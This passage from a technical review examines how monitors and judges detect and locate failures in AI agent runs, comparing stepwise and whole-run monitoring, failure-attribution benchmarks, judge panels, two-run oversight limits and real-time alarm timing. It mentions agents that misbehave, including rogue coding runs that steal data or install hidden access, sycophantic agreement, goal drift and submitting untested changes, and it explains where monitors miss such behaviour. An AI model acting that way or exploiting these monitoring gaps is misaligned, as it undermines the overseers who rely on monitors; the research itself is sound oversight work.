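In the stepwise condition, the monitor decides after each step whether that step introduces the first error. Any yes flags the solution, and the earliest yes is taken as the error's location. Scores are lower than when the monitor reads the whole solution, but Yeadon and colleagues warn against treating the gap as the performance lost by monitoring a model while it works. The stepwise condition hides the later steps, presents the text in pieces and asks for many decisions instead of one, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. A twelve-step solution also gives the monitor twelve chances to raise a false alarm, so the risk accumulates across steps, as it does for probes.

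False alarms can't be the whole explanation, because the monitors also missed more of the faulty solutions (42.2%, compared with 38.3%). Hiding the later steps probably contributed, since a wrong assumption may only become obvious once it leads to an absurd result. A cleaner test would show the monitor the whole solution but still ask for a verdict on each step.

### What a trusted answer adds

When the monitors were given an answer marked as correct, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. This rise accounts for their large apparent improvement at checking reasoning. For the 24 solutions with a correct answer but an error in the reasoning, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0). This is no evidence of improvement, though 24 solutions are too few to establish a decline.

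A program could do better than the average monitor without reading any reasoning, by flagging every solution whose answer differs from the trusted one. It would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of (0.776 + 1)/2 = 0.888. But it would miss the 24 faulty solutions that reach the correct answer, and it would not identify the faulty step in any solution.

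Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors solutions that ended in a wrong answer, along with that answer labeled as correct. The monitors' flag rate for these solutions was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had identified the exact first false step when given no answer. In 98 of these, it passed the same solution when given the false answer.

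The researchers also paired sound solutions with a wrong answer labeled as the correct one. Flagging rose by 58.0 points, and 83% of the new flags blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. A monitor given reason to expect an error can therefore blame a step when none is at fault. This matters for studies of failed agent runs, where the judge is usually told beforehand that the run failed.

The 24 errors behind correct answers also show that the first false step often has no consequences. Eight were in exploratory passages or were later repaired, seven were side claims, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the requested result. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is added. The model correctly answered that it goes down, but argued from a drop in amplitude, which is the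 wrong quantity.

### Which agent failed, and when?

For agents, the question of blame is called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In each system, several agents with different roles, such as browsing the web or reading files, take turns. The researchers call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run $\tau$ with step $t$ corrected, the step to blame is

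$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

The definition takes the minimum because a run can contain several decisive mistakes, and the researchers chose to blame the earliest. The definition describes an experiment, but three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels before they discussed them.

In the original tests, mostly with GPT-4o, the best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the faulty step was right 14.2% of the time. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while reading step by step usually worked best for finding the exact step, unlike in the physics study. Reading step by step lost that advantage when near misses counted. On the long logs, when any answer within five steps counted as correct, reading everything at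 once scored 43.1% and reading step by step scored 33.6%.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these results for the same dataset:

| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
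| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The percentages for the long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, so the difference in step accuracy between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 probably amounts to a single run. The gap between agent accuracy and step accuracy is much larger. On long logs, Opus 5 identifies the right agent more than twice as often as the right step.

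Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Its best method, run on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, named the responsible role in 51.1% of runs and the exact step in 24.1%. Always naming the role most often at fault in each of the five sources of runs would have scored 40.3%, so the 51.1% overstates the method's skill at identifying roles.

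### Different definitions blame different steps

Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 10, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 12. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame step 12, because the run could still have recovered until then. Zhang, Feng and colleagues would blame step 10, because they look for the step that introduced the error and exclude later steps that only pass it on. A judge that names the same step under both definitions must be wrong under at least one of them.

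*Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a coding run in which the fault could be pinned to any of three steps. At step 2, the agent tries to enter a project folder, but the command fails without any message and the agent starts building a website in the wrong place. By step 6, it has committed to the wrong folder, and it never reconsiders. The first visible sign of trouble comes at step 23, when another command returns an error saying that the folder isn't a code repository. A developer looking for the mistake should look at step 2, but a monitor that waits for an error message would detect nothing until step 23.

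Even with one definition, a single fault can span several recorded steps. In a travel-planning run from *LongRCA Bench*, an agent treats the nightly prices of several hotels as prices for two nights. It does this in a single output, which the log splits into steps 73 to 77. The reference label is step 73, although the hotel in the final plan comes from step 74. A judge that answers 74 has found the fault but scores zero for the exact step.

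### Do several judges do better than one?

Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the average correlation between the errors of $k$ judges is $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

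independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%.

A panel that pools its findings can gain much more. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses several language models that read a solution independently and list its defects with step numbers. The models then debate the defects under a moderator, which sees only the discussion and writes the final list. The researchers tested this on 200 solutions to competition maths problems, in which people had marked every faulty step. They scored it with balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps found and the share of sound steps left alone.

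A jury of three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3, compared with 69.3 for the best single copy and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. The jury cost $12.35 to run, and Opus cost $79.13. GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, so a strong enough single judge can still outperform the jury.

Taking a majority vote on each step did badly because the jurors often found different faults. If three jurors each find 60% of the faulty steps independently, a majority vote catches about 65% of them, while merging the jurors' lists catches about 94%. Merging the lists captured most of the benefit of the debate and beat it in two of six juries. This helps explain why Kohli's panel gained so little, since a vote on one question can't combine the different faults that jurors find.

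The jury's task was also easier in one respect, because it had to find all the faulty steps but not decide which of them was to blame. The solutions averaged 9.3 steps, of which about 3.9 were faulty. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about blame. It scored, from 0 to 1, how well a ranking of suspect steps matched the rankings of human experts. On long runs, one reading each by three different models scored up to 0.496, while three readings by the best single model scored 0.440.

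Knowing where a fault is also gives a model only part of what it needs to repair it. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a model retry 877 solutions that a jury had flagged, of which 57.6% already had the right answer. The model answered correctly 71.2% of the time when it received only the numbers of the faulty steps, and 76.2% when it also received a diagnosis and the severity of each fault. Both results come from retries with feedback, so they don't show how much a retry without feedback would have gained.

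### Poor judges, or faults without a single location?

People also disagree about where agent runs go wrong. In *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of annotators agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. Counting choices within five steps of each other as agreement raised step agreement only to 50.3%, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Many disagreements in the physics pilot were between neighbouring steps, so they may have been about where an error first becomes explicit, but annotators of long agent runs often blame quite different events.

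We can't tell from the agreement rate alone why annotators disagree. Suppose every run has one faulty step and each annotator finds it 63% of the time. If their wrong guesses never coincide, two annotators agree in about 40% of runs. They also agree in about 40% of runs if every run has two equally good candidates and each annotator names one of them at random 90% of the time. Better annotators would agree more often in the first case, but in the second even perfect annotators would agree only half the time.

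In and colleagues favour the second explanation. They had three experts mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts and 56.1% by only one. In one of their examples, one analyst blames an agent for not searching the web first, while another accepts its decision to start with code. The researchers conclude that models had seemed poor at attribution mainly because earlier datasets allowed only one answer. This conclusion goes too far, because some steps marked by a single expert may be that expert's mistakes, and the experts may have differed in how serious a flaw had to be before they marked it.

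The monitors' results on 19 of the faulty physics solutions are also direct evidence of poor judging. The physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the first false step in these solutions, but the monitors named it only 38.2% of the time without a trusted answer. Missing information also makes judging worse. When Chen, Wang and colleagues gave judges each agent's inputs, as well as its outputs and details of the system, step accuracy rose from 17% to 30%.

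Judges also stop looking too soon. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, told judges to challenge their first diagnosis and look for evidence they hadn't read. On logs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, this raised Opus 4.8's score for naming the kind of failure from 0.471 to 0.608. Simply asking it to reconsider gave 0.479. The gain in locating the failure was smaller. On another set of long logs, Opus found the earliest harmful passage in 5 of 33 runs instead of 3. On short logs, extra rounds often turned right answers into wrong ones.

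Zheng and colleagues argue that models encode information about faults that their answers don't reveal. The small model Qwen2.5-7B identified the faulty step in at most 14.3% of short logs, but a probe on its activations identified it in 47.6%. However, the probe was trained on labelled logs, while the model answered without such training, so some of the difference may come from the probe learning where annotators tend to place the blame.

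Both explanations are partly right, and only an experiment can distinguish them for a given run. A researcher can correct one suspect step, let the agent continue and see whether it succeeds, then do the same for the other suspect steps. If only one correction works reliably, the fault lies in that step. If a failure needs two mistakes together, correcting either one prevents it, and blaming the earlier one is only a convention. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides blame in such cases using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added. In a simulated system with two interacting steps, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third step almost zero.

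Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about which part of an agent's history caused a failure should rest on such reruns, because one can't tell from a log whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. But restarting an agent from the middle of a run is harder than resampling a reasoning trace, since the files, tools and random events have to be the same too. In a test without a language model, they restored 24 saved states of an environment whose tools failed at random 20% of the time. In 20 cases, the continuation differed from the original run, even though restored copies of the same state always matched one another. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

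## What shows only in a whole agent run, or across several runs?

Some failures lie in how an agent's steps fit together rather than in any one step. To study them, researchers need a record of the whole run, a way to divide it, and sometimes a second run for comparison.

### What counts as one agent step?

The *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a standard from the agent-testing framework Harbor, records a run as a numbered list of steps. An agent step again covers one model call, and each result includes the identifier of the tool call that produced it. In Harbor's example, a user asks for Alphabet's share price (step 1), the agent calls a search tool and gets back $185.35 (step 2), and the agent reports the price (step 3). Only two of these are agent steps, so the run is two or three steps long depending on whether the researcher counts the user's message.

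The software around an agent usually logs smaller events. NVIDIA's *Module atif* describes a converter that creates an agent step when the model finishes writing and later attaches the tool's result. The converter skips the event that marks the start of a tool call, because the model's output already contains the call.

A record can also omit what the agent saw. When Zhao and colleagues converted runs to this format, they replaced images with placeholders, so a reader can't check whether an agent misread a screenshot.

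### Grouping steps into subtasks

*AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) groups steps by the work they contribute to. A language model reads a run, marks the points where the work changes, and names each stretch with a short verb phrase. It then looks for smaller changes within each stretch. A whole run might be named "deploy git server", with "diagnose SSH access" starting at step 4 and "verify web endpoint" at step 15.

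They compared the result with 2,948 stages that people had marked in 405 coding runs. The method scored 0.764 out of 1 for grouping the same operations together as people did, while grouping by type of command scored 0.541. On a stricter score that counts only cuts in exactly the same place, the method reached 0.480, so its groups are more reliable than its exact boundaries. Most errors were extra cuts inside a stage that people had marked, which matter less than groups that mix two kinds of work.

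Researchers can add up work across runs because the same names recur. In three failed attempts to deploy a Git server, diagnosing authentication accounted for 21% of the operations but 46% of the tokens. Grouping by command type hid this, because 102 of the 105 authentication operations were labeled only "run".

### Splitting a run that is too long to read

A long run may not fit in the context window of the language model judging it. Cutting the run at fixed intervals can separate a command from its result, so the judge can't determine whether the command worked. Cutting between ATIF steps mostly avoids this, because each step includes both the command and its result. Other logs store the two as separate entries, so a cut between entries can still separate them.

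The CodeArts Model Team's *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure for such logs, called STITCH:

1. A rule marks the safe places to cut, such as after a tool's result or at a new user instruction. A place where a tool call is still pending is unsafe.
2. The program cuts at the first safe place after a minimum length, or at a maximum length if it finds none.
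3. A language model reads the first piece, divides it into subtasks, scores each from 1 to 10, and summarises the state of the work. It reads the next piece together with this summary, updates the summary, and continues to the end.
4. A final evaluation uses the descriptions and scores of all the subtasks to judge whether the agent followed a coherent strategy, finished the task or got stuck in a loop.

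If $t_{k-1}$ is the previous cut and $S_k$ the set of safe places at least $L_{\min}$ entries after it, the next cut is

$$t_k = \min\big(S_k \cup \{t_{k-1} + L_{\max}\}\big)$$

Suppose the minimum is 20 entries and the maximum is 30. If entry 20 is a command and entry 21 is its result, the program first cuts after entry 21. If calls are still pending at every entry from 20 to 30, the program cuts after entry 30 anyway, which can separate a command from its result.

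The team used STITCH to choose training data. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 26.6% of the problems in a standard software test before training, 34.4% after training on runs selected by a simpler method, and 43.4% after training on runs selected by STITCH. The selection was useful, but it also used a statistical filter on whole runs. Better training results don't show that the merged verdict matches what a judge would conclude from reading everything.

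Zhang and colleagues used a related procedure in *LongRCA Bench*. It makes $m+2$ model calls for a run with $m$ segments: one for each segment, to summarise it, one to group neighbouring summaries into phases, and one to name the faulty step. Both procedures depend on summaries, which may omit a detail that becomes important only later.

### When every action is acceptable and the sequence is not

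A hypothetical agent that pays invoices is allowed to update a supplier's bank details, and to pay once it has confirmed the account with the supplier.

| Agent step | What the agent does | Judged alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens an invoice for £4,800 | Part of the task |
| 2 | Confirms the account on file with the supplier | The required check |
| 3 | Finds a message with new bank details and updates the file | Permitted |
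| 4 | Pays the account on file | Permitted after a check |

The agent confirmed the old account and paid the new one. If steps 2 and 3 had been swapped, with the supplier confirming the new details, the run would have been fine. Both runs contain the same four actions, so counting actions can't distinguish them.

The missing rule is that a confirmation must come after the latest change to the account and before the payment. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) provides a language for writing such rules about the order and state of tool calls, and software that enforces them while the agent runs. This works only if someone has thought of the rule in advance.

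Splitting the run could also hide the problem. If a cut falls before step 4 and the summary reads "supplier details confirmed and updated", the judge of the second piece can't tell whether the confirmation or the update came first.

*AgentHazard* (2026) contains 2,653 test cases in which a series of plausible steps serves a harmful objective, and the harm often becomes apparent only from the whole run. Problems that show only across several steps also occur in ordinary use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders for restaurant brands. People read all the test transcripts, and the system's built-in judge had caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems they confirmed. It caught replies in the wrong language, which show up in a single turn, but missed problems that could be found only by keeping track of the conversation, such as what was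 in the cart or whether the customer had confirmed. The judge's scoring guide covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, which may explain part of the failure.

A judge that sees the whole run can still misjudge it. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), one judge was given complete computer-use runs without the instructions. It called 98.9% of them successful, whether or not they matched the instruction they were paired with. A judge can recognise finished work, such as the paid invoice in the invoice example, and overlook the action that makes it unacceptable.

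*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on runs that became unsafe without any attacker, for instance because an agent sent money without confirming the recipient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 out of 100 at separating safe runs from unsafe ones, but 36.1 at locating the risky steps to within three steps and naming the exact type of failure. The scores aren't directly comparable because the second task involves more than locating the steps, but a judge can classify a run correctly without knowing where it went wrong.

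### A shared vocabulary for behaviour

To compare runs, researchers need labels that mean the same thing in each one. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces Act-ONOMY, a vocabulary built from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. Its 10 actions are grounding (exchanging information with users, tools or other agents), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. These divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. Executing, for example, includes terminating a run, which includes giving a final answer.

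Gao and colleagues had a language model label phrases in 100 runs from each of three agent systems. Executing made up 29.5% of the labels in SWE-agent and 17.3% in HyperAgent, both of which repair software. Reasoning made up 15.7% in SWE-agent and 24.0% in HyperAgent. The sampled runs dealt with different issues, so the systems themselves may differ less than these figures do.

The finer labels also suggested a pattern of failure. In one unsuccessful run, the agent noted that it should test its change, recognised that it couldn't run the server, and submitted the change anyway. Gao and colleagues then looked for this pattern in 32 runs and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. If five such runs were divided between the two groups at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the pattern needs testing on more runs.

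They checked the labels by comparing annotators on the same passages. The table gives kappa for each comparison.

| Annotators | Passages | Actions | Sub-actions | Finest categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 90 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| People and models (range over three models) | 36 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Three models with one another | 523 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

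The 10 actions are reliable enough to compare profiles, but the finest categories, which the "submit anyway" pattern depends on, are not. At that level, the models agree with one another much more than people do. This is partly because the comparison includes only passages that all three models picked out, but the models may also share habits that people don't. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

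### Do models have stable traits?

Zhao and colleagues used the 10 actions to look for traits that a model shows across many tasks. They collected 345,667 runs and analysed 8% of them. They excluded, for example, runs with several agents or fewer than five agent steps, and they kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and surrounding software.

They computed 318 features of each run, 211 from the action labels, such as how often planning follows reasoning, and 107 from a program that counts words by category. After adjusting for the task and the software, they kept the 79 features that passed three tests. A model's average had to be similar in two random halves of its runs on a task. Models had to differ in similar ways from task to task. And at least 10% of the remaining variation had to lie between models rather than between runs of the same model.

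Factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together, reduced these to six traits: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. The names are loose, since a "responsible" model is one that writes words like "we", "please" and "thanks".

The third test shows why finding such traits takes many runs. If a share $\rho$ of a feature's variation lies between models, the reliability of an average over $n$ runs is

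$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For many of the label-based features that passed, $\rho$ was about 0.2, so a single run has a reliability of about 0.2, while an average over 30 runs has a reliability of about 0.88. A model can therefore have a stable trait that is only a weak predictor of what it will do in the next run.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the traits with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. Models that scored higher on extraversion in the questionnaire were hardly more energetic in their runs, with a correlation of 0.07. Across all pairs of traits and questionnaire scores, the correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute size. The researchers call this a knowledge–action gap and note that the matching correlations in people are around 0.30.

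The study shows that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what a model does. It is weaker evidence that models are less consistent than people, because the reported p-values imply a sample of only about 65 models. With that sample, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.07 runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.31. The trait may also be a poor match for extraversion, since "energetic" models are those that write phrases like "let me check" and "Great, I can see".

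To check the action labels, one person labelled only 56 steps from eight runs. Agreement with the labelling model had a kappa of 0.30 over all actions, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. Planning and reasoning are central to the planful and deliberate traits. The model found planning in 22 steps, and the person found it in 11.

Random labelling errors largely cancel out over almost a million steps, but consistent ones don't. If the labelling model mistakes a certain turn of phrase for planning, the planful trait partly measures wording. The stability tests wouldn't reveal this, because a model's wording is stable too. The other four traits come from word counts, so they don't depend on these labels.

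### What needs two runs

Suppose a user makes a true claim to a model, and the model agrees. An honest model and one that agrees with everybody would write the same reply. To tell them apart, someone has to ask again while taking the opposite view.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studies properties of this kind. Another is whether a service's reply to one customer depended on a different customer's data. If $P_0$ is the distribution of transcripts from acceptable runs and $P_1$ the distribution from unacceptable ones, the balanced accuracy of any monitor that reads a single transcript is at most

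$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

The total variation distance, TV, is 0 when each transcript is equally common in both kinds of run and 1 when no transcript occurs in both. At 0, even a perfect reader can only guess which kind of run produced a transcript.

Xu constructed exchanges with a distance of 0 for the customer-data question and used language models as monitors. The second run repeated the request with the other customer's data changed.

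| What the monitor had | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% |
| One transcript and instructions to imagine a second run | 50.4% |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% |
| Two actual runs and a rule for comparing them | 90.0% |

For agreement with the user, monitors given two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual monitors ranged from 50% to 100%. A monitor that can compare runs for one property may not be able to do so for another.

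Monitors can avoid some failures on single transcripts. Xu also tested cases with a distance of 1, such as a reply that gives a blood type as the user's delivery address. A 20-line program identified all of these, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. When Xu told seven of them to check whether the value suited the question, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. So a monitor's failure on one transcript doesn't by itself show that a second run is necessary.

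Xu then varied the length of the transcripts from 2 to 64 turns. Monitors given one transcript stayed at chance at every length. When given two runs and the rule, two of seven monitors lost up to 39 percentage points as the transcripts grew, while the other five held steady or improved by up to nine. The average declined smoothly, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. Results on short transcripts didn't predict which monitors would fail, so a developer has to test each monitor at the lengths it will face. The transcripts were synthetic and the models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old. Current monitors may do better, although the limit on single transcripts is mathematical and applies to them too.

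Two runs may also be too few, because models vary from one run to the next. Xu proves that when a changed input only shifts how often a reply occurs, the number of runs needed to detect the shift grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting a shift of five percentage points takes about four times as many runs as detecting one of ten. The hiring bias that Macar and colleagues studied was also visible only across hundreds of traces.

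### What coarse units lose

A verdict on a whole run doesn't show when the behaviour changed. *ATBench* (2026), a collection for testing safety monitors, labels each run as safe or unsafe but doesn't label individual steps. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines the onset of drift as the step from which a run no longer fits any faithful way of doing the task. It adds that an agent may return to the task for a while and then drift again, which a single verdict can't represent. Zhao and colleagues' features divide a run into thirds at most, so they can locate a change in a 34-step run only to within about 11 steps. Timing matters because behaviour at the start may not last. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most models did extremely well on single-turn tests, but many drifted from their goals over long contexts.

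Totals also don't show why a run failed. Zheng and colleagues compared failed and successful attempts at the same web tasks in a set of 440 runs. Failed runs spent 44.6% of their steps on recovery, such as retrying and searching again, compared with 12.0% in successful runs. The retrying may have caused the failures, or something may have blocked every way of completing the task and caused both. Finding out would require a rerun with the right step changed, and that step is harder to find in longer runs. On the longest quarter of runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points.

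Profiles can hide rare events. The three Git runs used 4.6 million tokens in total. A command that deletes the wrong folder might take 50 tokens, about 0.001% of that, so it would be invisible in a profile of token use. A profile based on the 10 actions would count it as executing, like every harmless command around it.

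## Should a monitor judge each action or the whole run?

A monitor that checks each command before it runs can stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder if the run so far shows which one it should delete. A monitor that waits until the end can also use later evidence, such as a failed search for the missing files, but it is too late to prevent the deletion.

A monitor that judges an action before it happens can still read the steps that led to it. When the invoice agent from the previous section is about to pay, the payment request alone looks routine. A monitor that also reads the three earlier steps can detect that the agent confirmed the old bank details and then changed them, and it can stop the payment. No early verdict can take later steps into account, but designers can choose how many earlier steps the monitor reads, depending largely on cost.

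Later steps sometimes matter for judging an earlier one. In the coding run that went wrong at step 2 but showed no sign of trouble until step 23, a monitor judging step 2 would have had to work out that a command had failed silently.

### Designs between the two extremes

With a sliding window, the monitor reads the proposed action and the last few steps. In periodic review, it reads the run so far every few steps. A cascade runs a check that takes little compute on every step and calls a monitor that needs more only for some of them. The table compares how many tokens a language model has to read under each design, for a hypothetical run of 200 steps with 1,000 tokens each.

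| Design | What the language model reads | When the verdict comes | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action alone | The current step | Before the action | 200,000 |
| Sliding window | The current step and the five before it | Before the action | 1.2 million |
| Everything so far | All steps up to the current one | Before the action | 20.1 million |
| Periodic review | All steps so far, once every five steps | Up to four steps late, plus reading time | 4.1 million |
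| Cascade | The six-step window, for a quarter of the steps | Before the action | 0.3 million |
| Finished run | All steps, once | After the run | 200,000 |

Reading the whole run so far doesn't have to take this much compute in practice, because the software can store the monitor's activations for text it has already read. The monitor still delays every action.

Periodic review avoids the delay by letting the agent keep working while the review runs. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for Meta's coding agents. It looks for loops, failed tool calls and departures from the user's instructions, which they found in about 29% of runs. After each action, the software checks for a finished review and, if the reviewer found a problem, adds advice to the text the agent reads.

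In one experiment, a reviewer checked agents every five steps, giving advice to some and only recording problems for others. It found a problem in 15.1% of reviews with advice and 18.6% without. In a separate 15-day trial, the system reduced the number of times engineers had to step in per session by 4.2%. These modest effects are more informative than the paper's headline figure, that agents recovered in 91% of the runs with a single intervention, because that figure has no comparison group. Nanda and colleagues also noticed that some agents had already recovered on their own when late advice arrived. Late advice is acceptable when an agent is stuck in a loop, which mostly wastes tokens, but not when the agent is making a payment.

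*Cadence* (2026) criticises the fixed interval because reviews come equally often whatever the agent is doing, whether reading files or deleting them. The paper also describes LivePlan, a system that records the run as a graph of actions and blocks an action that completes a known bad pattern, such as a loop. It asks a language model for advice only after blocking an action. This method is fast and precise, but someone has to adapt the patterns by hand for each new agent.

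*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) uses a similar first pass. Before the agent executes an action it has chosen, a program provisionally adds the action to a graph of the run and checks the graph for signs of drift. Even a check that takes very little compute can draw on the whole run this way, because it updates a stored summary instead of rereading the text.

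Checks that take little compute can miss some kinds of failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a running score that builds up while an agent's steps look abnormal and takes about 163 microseconds to update. The score detected 51% of the cases in which an agent used excessive privileges and 47% of those in which an agent relied on a tool's output without checking it, but only 4% of the cases of inaccurate information. A language model acting as judge did badly on different kinds of failure than the score did.

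A cascade may not be the right way to combine the score and the judge. If the judge reads only the steps that raised an alert, it can't catch anything the score misses, so about 96% of the inaccurate information would still go undetected. To benefit from the judge's different strengths, a developer also has to send it some steps that raised no alert.

### Does the alarm come at the right moment?

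In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested when monitors raise alarms. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3 to generate 9,429 runs of coding agents, averaging about 13 steps, from 127 patterns of security incident, such as stealing or destroying data and installing hidden access for later. For each rogue run, they told the model at which step the agent should first misbehave. Four annotators with security backgrounds helped to check the results.

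Call the first harmful step $s_r$ and the step of the monitor's first alarm $s_d$. The Early Intervention Rate (EIR) is the share of detected rogue runs in which the alarm comes at the harmful step or within $k$ steps after it:

$$\mathrm{EIR}_k = \frac{\text{number of rogue runs with } s_r \le s_d \le s_r + k}{\text{number of rogue runs with any alarm}}$$

Felicia and colleagues set $k$ to 3. Suppose a run has 13 steps and the agent first misbehaves at step 6. An alarm at any step from 6 to 9 counts as timely. An alarm at step 4 doesn't count, because the agent hasn't misbehaved yet, and one at step 11 is too late. If the monitor raised its alarm at a random step, its chance of being timely would be 4 in 13, or 31%.

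Suppose a monitor watches ten such runs. It flags three too early, four in time and one too late, and it never flags the other two. Its EIR is 4/8 = 0.5, because the two runs it never flagged are left out. A monitor can therefore score well by not flagging difficult runs, so the EIR has to be read together with recall, the share of rogue runs that the monitor flags at all.

The main test used 216 runs, half of them rogue, from incident patterns not used to develop the monitors. One monitor searched each step for 847 text patterns associated with security problems. Another enforced 23 categories of rules, such as network access. The others were GPT-4.1-mini and a cascade that combined it with the pattern matcher. The last column below multiplies EIR by recall.

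| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | EIR | Rogue runs flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 20% |
| Rule enforcement | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | 2% |
| Language model | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 30% |

The pattern matcher flagged 86% of the rogue runs, but its timing was no better than raising an alarm at a random step of every run, which gave an EIR of 0.24. The matcher's alarms came an average of five steps before the first harmful action, because ordinary work also contains text that matches its patterns.

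Accuracy reveals this failure and recall hides it, although Felicia and colleagues say it is completely invisible to accuracy, recall and F1. The pattern matcher flagged harmless runs almost as often as rogue ones, so its accuracy was only 54%, where guessing gives 50%. The EIR would add more in a comparison of two monitors with similar false-alarm rates. Felicia and colleagues also conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time use, but they tested only one pattern matcher with one set of rules, which is too little to support that conclusion.

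The cascade does poorly because the pattern matcher raises false alarms that the language model never reviews. The pattern matcher classifies the steps it is confident about and passes the remaining 26% to the language model, which cuts the cost from about $0.30 to $0.08 per thousand steps. If the pattern matcher could pass steps on but not raise alarms itself, like the probe in Anthropic's safeguards, every alarm would have to come from the language model. The cascade would then flag at most 5.6% of the harmless runs, though it would still miss whatever the pattern matcher failed to pass on.

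### How many earlier steps should the monitor read?

Felicia and colleagues varied how many earlier steps the language model read on another 1,278 of their runs. Its EIR was 0.52 with only the current step, 0.56 with three earlier steps, 0.59 with five, and 0.55 with all of them. They conclude that five is best and that older steps dilute the useful evidence.

The benefit of some context is plausible, but the evidence that more context does harm is weak. Up to step 6, "five earlier steps" and "all earlier steps" give the monitor exactly the same text, and these runs average only about 13 steps. The monitor flagged roughly 390 of the 639 rogue runs in each condition, so each EIR has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Treated as separate samples, the scores for five steps and for all steps differ by only about one standard error. (The conditions shared the same runs, so the comparison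 may be somewhat more precise than that.)

The EIR also fell as the runs got longer. To interpret this fall, we can estimate how often an alarm at a random step would be timely. The estimates below follow the rules for generating the runs, in which every length is equally likely and the harmful step can be anywhere from the second to the second-last.

| Length of run | Language model | Pattern matcher | Random step (estimated) |
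|---|---|---|---|
| 3–8 steps | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 9–14 steps | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
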